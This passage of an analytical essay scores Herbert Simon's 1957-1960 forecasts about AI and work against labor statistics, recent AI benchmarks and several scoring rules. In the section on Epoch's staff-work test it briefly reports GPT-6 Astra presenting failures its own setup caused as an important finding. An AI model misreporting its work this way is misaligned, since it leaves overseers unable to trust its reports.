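| Craft workers, including mechanics | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| Operatives, including drivers | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| Laborers outside farming | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Service workers | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Farm workers | 7.9 | 2.8 |

According to Levy and Murnane's *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Simon expected a shift away from factory and clerical work. He was right about factory work, as operatives, most of whom ran machines, fell from 18.2 to 14.2 percent of the employed. But clerical workers became much more common, and in the mid-1980s Hunt and Hunt still described them as the largest occupational group in the economy in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*.

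Nearly all of the shift came after Simon's deadline. Levy and Murnane report that factory and clerical jobs together employed more than half of working adults in 1970 and less than 40 percent by 2004. In the survey, the combined share of these jobs fell only from 51.4 percent in 1960 to 50.3 percent in 1980.

He was most confident that more people would work in jobs where face-to-face "personal service" was an important part. The survey doesn't record how much time people spend with customers or patients, but this forecast probably came true, because service workers increased slightly, as did professionals, who include teachers and nurses. His guess that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen" had not come true by 1980. Sales workers made up nearly 12 percent of the employed in 1985, but much of the increase came from the new categories, which moved cashiers from clerical work to sales.

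Simon also expected that machines would not cause mass unemployment, and on the whole he was right. The unemployment rate rose from 5.5 percent in 1960 to 7.1 percent in 1980, a recession year, and was 7.2 percent in 1985. But the number of people with jobs grew from about 66 million to 107 million over the same 25 years.

His income forecast was less accurate. He had expected an average of $14,000 a year in 1986, measured in 1966 dollars. The average family received about $35,000 in 1986, but prices had more than tripled since 1966, so this was worth only about $10,300 in 1966 dollars.

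### Later judgments of the workforce forecasts

Langlois wrote in 2002 that the predictions in Simon's essay on the corporation "hold up remarkably well". He supported this more with examples than with statistics. Automatic switches replaced telephone operators but needed highly trained technicians to maintain them. Automated tellers reduced the number of human tellers in banks, but the automat, a restaurant that served food from machines, did not displace waiters.

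Levy and Murnane went further and wrote that Simon would have won any prize for foretelling the future of work. He does very well against their comparison, a committee of prominent scientists and economists who warned President Johnson in 1964 that computers would soon create mass unemployment. Teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the essay "remarkably prescient" about jobs and a little too optimistic about computers. Levy taught at MIT, so this may not be an independent opinion.

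These judgments are fair to the essay but lenient about its dates. Readers in 2002 or 2004 could see that clerical work was shrinking, but in 1985, the year the essay was about, they would have seen it growing. *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an online guide to his work, disagrees more broadly, saying that Simon was wrong about the long-term impact of computerization but that everyone was.

Levy and Murnane also found a division among workers that does not appear in the forecasts they and Langlois quote. Jobs increased mainly at the top of the pay scale, among managers, doctors and engineers, and less so at the bottom, among janitors and security guards. The jobs that disappeared were in the lower middle. In 1979 a 30-year-old man with a bachelor's degree earned 17 percent more than one with only a high school diploma. By 2004 the gap was more than 50 percent. People who lost clerical and factory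 jobs could therefore find work, as Simon expected, and still be worse off.

### Whether machines stayed narrow

Langlois also predicted that machines would remain "idiots-savants", very good at one thing and useless at everything else. He thought such specialized machines would still make economic sense even if engineers learned to build more flexible ones.

Langlois reasoned that firms can usually simplify a task more cheaply than they can build a machine to handle its complications. Dell's automated system for selling computers let customers choose from a long menu of processors and memory. It couldn't make small talk about a customer's grandchildren, and Langlois saw no reason for Dell to want that. He expected machines to handle variation that designers can list in advance, such as square and round pegs on an assembly line, and people to handle surprises, such as a whale or a bowl of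 petunias.

General-purpose language models have proved him wrong about desk work. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model as the best available at using a computer, browsing the web, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. A narrow specialist could hardly lead in all of these fields.

Langlois's argument was about cost, and the cost of flexibility has changed. Training such a model is extremely expensive, but once trained, it can take on another kind of task for very little, so one broad model can be cheaper than a hundred narrow programs. In factories, though, every extra robot arm costs money whatever software controls it, and a machine built for one part may still be the best buy. His distinction between pegs and whales also remains useful, since today's models still do worse when the task is not clearly defined.

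### Freelance projects and staff work

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid computer work AI can finish without help. It consists of 240 real projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects include architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

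The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three human reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. This standard is slightly harsh, because the freelancer's work is already known to have been completed successfully. Nobody has tested how often a second freelancer, given the same brief, would match the first.

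When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. In less than a year the best score rose to 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved this score, and newer models have come out since.

Fable 5 still failed on five projects out of six. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The center judged Fable 5's design much better than earlier attempts but unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In an architectural project, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 used an image generator to make a handsome picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

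Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If every project had reached that limit, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for the freelancers' work. Many runs stopped before the limit, so the real cost was lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the one acceptable result in six. Simon's distinction between what machines can do and what it pays to use them for still matters.

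Epoch AI, a research institute, tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results in October against the institute's standards for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

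The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything requiring judgment. GPT‑6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding. However, Hong and colleagues had dropped the task of drawing a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. The institute now partly automates that step.

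Both tests leave out much of what an employee does. The freelance index excludes physical labor, contact with clients and work that takes a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index and two similar tests would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

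### The length of software tasks

Models are much stronger at writing software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures their ability by how long a human expert needs for the tasks they can complete. If an expert needs *t* hours for a task, METR's method assumes roughly that the chance of the model succeeding is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* measures how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't do 12-hour tasks reliably. If *b* is 1, it completes 80 percent of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 10 percent of 108-hour tasks.

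Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low. Cotra also warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test contained few long tasks and the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

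The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons had been doubling about every four months. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff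 considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an AI model that worked on a programming task for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. Few employees work alone for that long, though working for a long time doesn't necessarily mean succeeding at the task.

### AI research and young workers

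AI companies have a strong reason to automate their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate, and they may miss poor judgment in similar models. Epoch AI wrote in an October article that AI could not yet automate this research but would claim that it could.

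AI has had a limited effect on employment so far, as Simon would have expected. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that AI had not displaced workers on a large scale, but that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This fits the pattern in the tests, because beginners tend to get the well-defined tasks that models do best.

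Freelancers have kept some of their work by changing it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies profit from this kind of work, so they have an interest in an encouraging result. Still, the result is consistent with Simon's view that machines change the mix of jobs before they reduce the total.

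### Robots in unprepared surroundings

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a machine doing physical work in surroundings that nobody has simplified for it. They carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. Langlois had cited road transport as work that would be costly to automate, and listed truck drivers among the workers whose advantage over machines was safe. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) reports Uber's warning that driverless taxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run".

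Homes are harder, because a robot has to handle thousands of different objects as well as avoid them. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, showed robots clearing up kitchens and bedrooms in houses they had not been trained in. The robots completed many of the chores but made mistakes too often to meet the standard expected of a professional cleaner. Newer robots are probably better. In 2004 Levy and Murnane gave crossing a crowded room to take an apple from a bowl as an example of a task that computers could not yet do. Robots can now do it, but not reliably.

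### Thinking before eyes, hands and legs

Simon expected machines to match human thinking before they matched human eyes, hands and legs. He still held this view in 1983, when he told an audience that it was much easier to automate a college professor than a bulldozer operator. The record mostly supports him. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and it writes large programs, while robots still struggle to tidy a bedroom.

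The same order appears within desk work. Many of the freelance projects that AI fails require it to look closely at something, such as a ring or an animation. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents are weakest at operating graphical programs. They still could not transcribe music or test a computer game as it ran, though a skilled person can do either quickly. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models.

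Simon's order has exceptions. Factory robots took over manual work long before computers could write a decent letter, but only where engineers had arranged everything for them. Driverless taxis are a better counterexample, since they do a physical job in public while the best models still fail at most freelance desk projects. Simon's order therefore holds as a tendency but not as a strict sequence. His estimate of the interval was much further off. He allowed about ten years between machines that think like people and machines that can do everything, but more than fifty years after 1970, machines have fully achieved neither.

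### Work that machines still cannot do

"Any work" is a demanding phrase, because a single job that machines can't do is enough to make the forecast false. In December 2026 there are still several large groups of such jobs:

- **Skilled physical work in varied places**, such as repairing old plumbing or lifting and washing a patient.
- **Work that depends on taste or judgment**, such as designing a clear graphic or deciding which research question is worth a year's effort.
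- **Work that depends on close looking and listening**, including much 3D design and the transcription of music.

Customer service, tutoring and other work with clients is harder to classify because the freelance index excludes it, though machines already do some of it well.

The forecast has not come true even if "any work" is read leniently as "most kinds of paid work". The best published score on ordinary freelance projects is below one in six, and those projects exclude physical labor. The table gives verdicts for this forecast and for Simon's main forecasts about the workforce.

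| Forecast | 1980 | 1985 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any work | False | False | False |
| Machines can do most kinds of paid work (lenient reading) | False | False | False, but the gap is closing fast |
| Machines do not cause mass unemployment | True | True | True so far |
| A smaller share of people work in factories | True | True | True |
| A smaller share of people do clerical work | False | False | True |
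| A larger share of people do face-to-face work | Probably true | Probably true | Probably true |

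## How to score forecasts that come true late

Simon counted the four forecasts of 1957 as a success, while Dreyfus cited them as evidence that artificial intelligence was failing. They disagreed partly because they read the forecasts differently. They could also disagree about lateness, because a forecast that came true three decades late, as the chess one did, is not clearly right or wrong. Different rules for scoring such forecasts give very different results.

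### Hit or miss at the deadline

The simplest rule is to check whether the event happened by the deadline. Under this rule, all five forecasts missed on the strict reading, and only the theorem and music forecasts were hits on the lenient reading.

This rule is hard to manipulate, because the forecasters themselves set the dates. But it doesn't account for how late a forecast came true. If a computer had become chess champion in January 1968, the chess forecast would have scored no better than the labor forecast, which is still unfulfilled. The rule also doesn't account for difficulty. The music forecast, a hit under a lenient standard, counts as much as any other hit, even though a computer had met that standard before the banquet.

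### The timing ratio

The timing ratio is the number of years an event took divided by the number of years forecast. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39.5 years after the ten-year chess forecast, so the ratio is 3.95, or about 4, the same factor Simon named. If the computer had to beat the undisputed champion, the wait was 49 years and the ratio is 4.9. The theorem forecast has a ratio of 0.9 on the lenient reading and 6.9 on the strict one.

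An unfulfilled forecast has only a minimum ratio, which rises every year. Read strictly, the music and psychology forecasts have passed 6.9, and the labor forecast has passed 3.3. Leaving them out of an average would make Simon look more accurate than he was, because they may turn out to be his worst misses. The median avoids this problem. For all five forecasts, it is about 2 on the lenient reading and at least 6.9 on the strict one, however long the unfulfilled forecasts take.

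The ratio also depends on how much time the forecaster allowed. In a 1960 article that Dreyfus quotes, Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. If the first such theorems were the Erdős problems that AI solved around the start of 2026, his ratio is about 22. He missed by about as many years as Simon and Newell did on the strict reading of their theorem forecast, but his ratio is three times as high. Someone who allowed a century for the chess forecast would have had a ratio of 0.4 without knowing more about chess or computers than Simon did.

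### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, so a scorer has to assume them. Because they did not hedge, 90 percent for each forecast is a reasonable guess. A hit then scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a miss scores 0.9², or 0.81.

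If all four forecasts of 1957 missed, the average score is 0.81. If one hit and three missed, it is (0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 4, or 0.61. The table also gives the results for other assumptions.

| Assumed probability | None right (strict reading) | One right | Two right (lenient reading) | Three right (Simon's count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
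| 75% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave every forecast a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25. If we assume Simon and Newell were 90 percent confident in each forecast, they do better than that only if at least three came true on time. Even on the lenient reading, only two did, which gives them a much worse score.

The Brier score gives a forecaster credit for expressing doubt, which the other two rules do not. But it handles lateness no better than they do, because the chess forecast scores 0.81 whether a computer became champion in 1968, in 1997 or never.

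Strict scoring also counts four misses as four separate mistakes. If the forecasts were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of coming true, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 10,000. But all four relied on the same assumption about how fast heuristic programs would improve. If that assumption was wrong, they were likely to fail together, so the four misses may be closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

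### A waiting-time model

One way to take the length of the delay into account is to ask how surprising it would have been to the forecaster. The simplest model gives the event the same chance of happening every year until it does. If the chance of waiting more than ten years is 10 percent, then

chance of waiting more than *t* years = 0.1<sup>*t*/10</sup>

If an event has a 90 percent chance of happening within ten years, and the chance is the same every year, that chance is about 21 percent a year. For chess, the chance of waiting at least 39.5 years would then be 0.1<sup>3.95</sup>, or about 1 in 9,000. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for such a long wait, so a forecaster who believed the model would have to admit that something was wrong with it. The constant rate that best fits a single wait of 39.5 years is about 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a computer champion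 within ten years was only about 22 percent.

The figure of 1 in 9,000 depends heavily on the model. A constant rate gives even odds of a computer champion within three years, by November 1960, which Simon surely did not expect. If he had ruled out the first five years but still given a 90 percent chance by the tenth, the chance of such a long wait would be about 1 in 8 million.

A little doubt about the difficulty of the task can make a long delay much less surprising without reducing a forecaster's confidence in the deadline. Suppose Simon had allowed a 5 percent chance that chess was much harder than it looked, in which case the chance of success each year was only 2 percent, and had still given 90 percent overall for the first ten years. The chance of waiting at least 39.5 years would then be about 1 in 44.

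The model also ranks the labor forecast above the chess forecast, which is odd because a computer did beat the chess champion, while machines still cannot do all human work. The labor forecast allowed twenty years and has gone unfulfilled for 66, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,000 under the model, higher than the chance for the chess result.

### Why lateness needs a limit

Some writers excuse late forecasts. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* calls the labor forecast wrong but suggests that "maybe his mistake was only a matter of timing". That may be true, but the same excuse works for any forecast of something possible. If people forgive every delay, Simon's "within twenty years" no longer counts, and his forecast says only that machines could one day do any work, which no event could prove false.

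In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman joked that prophets should never make negative predictions. Forgiving every delay would also make this good advice, because a machine could disprove a negative prediction at any time, but nothing could disprove a positive one with no deadline.

The date also matters to anyone who has to act on a forecast. A chess player who was 20 in 1957 was nearly 60 when Deep Blue won, and could have had a full career without meeting a computer that played better than the champion. Someone who gave up chess in 1957 because of the forecast would have made a mistake, even though a computer eventually beat the champion.

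A scorer can give late forecasts partial credit instead of setting a fixed deadline. The score is the number of years forecast divided by the number of years taken, with a maximum of 1. The chess forecast then earns a quarter of a point, and an event that took a thousand years would earn almost nothing. This rule is arbitrary, but people can agree on it before they know the results, whereas someone who chooses a grace period afterward can make it long enough to save any late forecast they like.

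There is a good argument for giving Simon and Newell some credit apart from the timing, because in 1957 people disagreed about whether computers could do such things at all. According to Gelernter, the dominant opinion that year was that even his geometry program would not exist by 1960. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicted with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser found the book unpersuasive and points out that Taube never seems to explain why human brains do not face the same obstacle.

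In the same year, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a friend's chart that arranged computer scientists by how close they thought machines came to thinking. It ran from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking, and the friend had put Shannon a little toward the second end. Some observers were more optimistic than Simon. Dreyfus mentions a Russian researcher who called the ten-year estimate for chess conservative.

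How much credit Simon and Newell deserve depends on what informed people already believed. If those people had given even odds that a computer would ever beat the world champion, and Simon had given 90 percent, he would score 0.01 and they would score 0.25. If they had given 95 percent, their score would have been slightly better than his. Nobody took a poll on chess in 1957, so the size of the credit is a guess. The credit is also only for predicting that a computer would eventually win. Whether it would win within ten years needs a separate score, and being right about the eventual result does not make up for being wrong about the date.

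### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus quoted all four forecasts accurately and compared them with the programs of 1965. He admitted that it was too early for a definite test. But he saw early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving and translation. For example, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and researchers had mainly learned how complicated language is. Pattern recognition, the fourth area he reviewed, had been difficult from the start.

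Dreyfus thought that these difficulties had a common cause. People, he argued, process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot:

- **Fringe consciousness:** taking in the background without attending to it. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn.
- **Telling the essential from the accidental:** seeing which features of a problem matter before starting to work on it.
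- **Tolerance of ambiguity:** making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

Dreyfus concluded that more work along the same lines would not help. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an anthology on the subject, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

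The image is now closely associated with Dreyfus, but Simon credited it to Bellman in the 1994 interview with Stewart. Simon named no text and was recalling events from about thirty years earlier. Dreyfus used the image in print in December 1965 without crediting anyone. His paper grew out of a talk he gave in August 1964 at RAND, where Bellman worked, so either man could have heard it from the other.

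Simon also told Stewart that the history of early success and long disappointment was a myth that Dreyfus had started. He said the amount of published research showed that the field had progressed nicely for 35 years, and that even physics had a few great years separated by confusion. The comparison with physics is reasonable, but the number of papers is a poor answer to Dreyfus, because researchers can publish more every year without getting closer to their goal.

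The image leaves open that the moon can be reached another way. Dreyfus pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they had given up alchemy. How one judges Dreyfus therefore depends on whether later successes came from improving the methods of 1957. The success in chess largely did, since Deep Blue still searched through possible moves, with better methods and much faster hardware. Translation succeeded with a different approach, because today's language models do not follow rules that programmers wrote. This difference does not affect the scores of Simon and Newell, who did not specify a method.

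### The critics' denials under the same rules

Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four areas and said how far a digital computer could go in each. He set no deadlines, but we can check his claims.

| Area | His examples | Could a digital computer do it? | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Memorizing nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Yes | Right |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Yes | Right |
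| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs in mathematics with no general decision procedure | Only to a small extent | Wrong |
| Non-formal | Translating natural language, recognizing distorted patterns | No | Wrong |

The two correct verdicts were easy, because programs could already do most of those things in 1965. Both of his denials were wrong. He did see that a strong player could use a machine well to work out variations, as professionals now do when they prepare for games.

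The Brier score, where lower is better, gives a different result if the question is what would happen by November 1967. Suppose Dreyfus gave each of the four forecasts a 10 percent chance, and Simon and Newell gave each 90 percent. On the strict reading, Dreyfus scores 0.01 and Simon and Newell score 0.81. On the lenient reading, with two hits and two misses, both sides score 0.41 because each was confidently wrong about two forecasts. Dreyfus also had an easier task, since eight of the ten years had passed when he wrote. According to Simon and Newell's *Reply*, Bellman had already called the forecasts incorrect in March 1958, so he deserves more credit for the same judgment.

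In his hostile reply to Dreyfus, Papert separated three claims: that computers have some limit, that the field was stagnating, and that the limit was close. He objected that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless they know where it is. No achievement can refute the claim that a limit exists somewhere, just as no delay can refute a forecast without a deadline. The claim that the limit was close can be checked, and it was wrong.

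Papert also asked how anyone could measure stagnation, and complained that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the small machines of the first decade. He wrote that it was better to ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do, and the history of chess shows that he was right to ask this.

Muehlhauser is much kinder to Dreyfus, finding his 1965 criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and often misrepresented by the AI researchers who answered them. He thinks Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely, to mean a computer programmed by the methods of the time. On that reading Dreyfus did well, since programs made of explicit rules never translated well.

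But Dreyfus wrote in his summary that significant progress in the two difficult areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. He quoted Shannon, who had imagined a machine in which no component had a simple, easily described function. A neural network fits that description, yet it runs as a program on a digital computer. So although Dreyfus was right that explicit rules would not be enough, he was wrong that progress would need a different kind of computer.

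Later critics were no more careful about dates. Twenty-five years after the banquet, an essay in The New York Review of Books called the ambition to cover the whole range of human problems "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". That was a fair description, since no machine of the early 1980s came close, but it can't be scored as a forecast because, like Simon's phrase "in a visible future", it gives no date.

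### Wording and lateness in Simon's verdict

Simon counted every forecast except chess as fulfilled on time, and insisted to Stewart that "on these things I wasn't wrong". In 1998 emails with Rapaport, he joked about his readiness to make the forecasts again ("Some people never seem to learn") and called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology".

The table shows how many of the four forecasts had come true by various dates. It uses 2006 as the strict date for chess and the late 1970s as the lenient date for psychology.

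| Wording | By November 1967 | By September 1998 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reading | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lenient reading | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Simon's 1994 count | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In 1994 Simon used the same rule as his critics, counting a forecast as a hit only if it came true by its deadline. His count of three hits differs from the strict reading's zero only because he took the forecasts to require less. He remembered easier versions of the theorem and music forecasts, and treated the word "most" in the psychology forecast as a quibble.

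The rewording had begun by 1958, within about a year of the banquet. In a passage from that year that Dreyfus quotes, Newell, Shaw and Simon said they had predicted an "important mathematical theorem" and music "regarded as aesthetically significant". They had dropped "new", "considerable" and the mention of critics, but kept "discover and prove", which Simon omitted in his 1994 version.

The rule for scoring late forecasts matters more in 1998, because Deep Blue had won by then. Someone who read the forecasts leniently and forgave all delays could count four successes out of four. Simon did not explain how he was counting, but this is the easiest way to make sense of "highly successful". On the strict reading, there were still no successes in 1998, even with delays forgiven. Disagreement about these forecasts therefore comes more from how people read the wording than from how they score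 delays.

### How reviewers score old forecasts

Reviewers of other old forecasts have had the same difficulties. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much of value from forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to judge. One, from 1964, was for a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Similarly, the theorem forecast came true in either 1966 or 2026, depending on what counts as "important".

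Muehlhauser allows judging a vague forecast if all reasonable readings of it give the same answer. Under this rule, the chess, psychology and labor forecasts failed at their deadlines, and the theorem and music forecasts cannot be judged. The rule seems fairer than counting either five misses or two hits, though it gives a forecast no credit for coming true late.

He also found that forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and that there was usually no baseline, such as a poll from the same time, for judging how difficult a forecast had been. A rough baseline exists for machine labor. In his earlier review, Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that, and only the last group was right. Simon's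 twenty-year forecast was thus still a minority view among experts twelve years after he wrote, though most of them were also too optimistic.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach. He explains on his blog, Cold Takes, that he asked the research group Arb to score the nonfiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35 percent of the time. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) concludes in its abstract that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

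Arb used context to interpret vague wording. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Arb marked this incorrect because the surrounding text showed he meant travel for ordinary people. When a writer gave no date, Arb used the average period of that writer's other predictions. Simon's five forecasts allowed 12 years on average, so by this method his "visible future" would have ended in November 1969. His forecast that machines would match the range of the human mind would therefore have failed.

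Arb's three marks do not include one for late successes. But Karnofsky also had the predictions graded for difficulty, which addresses a weakness of all the rules above. The grades ran from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient prediction with no trend behind it. The lenient music forecast would get a 1, because the *Illiac Suite* already existed. The chess forecast would probably get a 4, because it predicted much faster progress than anyone had yet seen. Difficulty does not excuse a miss, but a success with the music forecast would be worth little because the forecast was so easy.

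### The five forecasts under every rule

The table uses an assumed probability of 90 percent for each forecast and counts the labor forecast from 1960. "Chance of the wait" is the probability, under the waiting-time model, of a wait at least as long as the actual one, or as the wait so far if the event has not happened. The five forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.81 on the strict reading and 0.49 on the lenient one. Their partial credit totals 0.35 points out of 5 on the strict reading and 2.75 on the lenient one.

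| Forecast | Reading | At the deadline | Timing ratio | Brier score | Chance of the wait | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Strict | Miss | 4.9 | 0.81 | 1 in 80,000 | 0.20 |
| Chess | Lenient | Miss | 4.0 | 0.81 | 1 in 9,000 | 0.25 |
| Theorem | Strict | Miss | 6.9 | 0.81 | 1 in 7.5 million | 0.15 |
| Theorem | Lenient | Hit | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in 8 | 1 |
| Music | Strict | Miss | Over 6.9 | 0.81 | 1 in 8 million | 0 so far |
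| Music | Lenient | Hit | About 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 3 | 1 |
| Psychology | Strict | Miss | Over 6.9 | 0.81 | 1 in 8 million | 0 so far |
| Psychology | Lenient | Miss | About 2 | 0.81 | 1 in 100 | 0.50 |
| Machine labor | Strict | Miss | Over 3.3 | 0.81 | 1 in 2,000 | 0 so far |
| Machine labor | Lenient | Miss | Over 3.3 | 0.81 | 1 in 2,000 | 0 so far |
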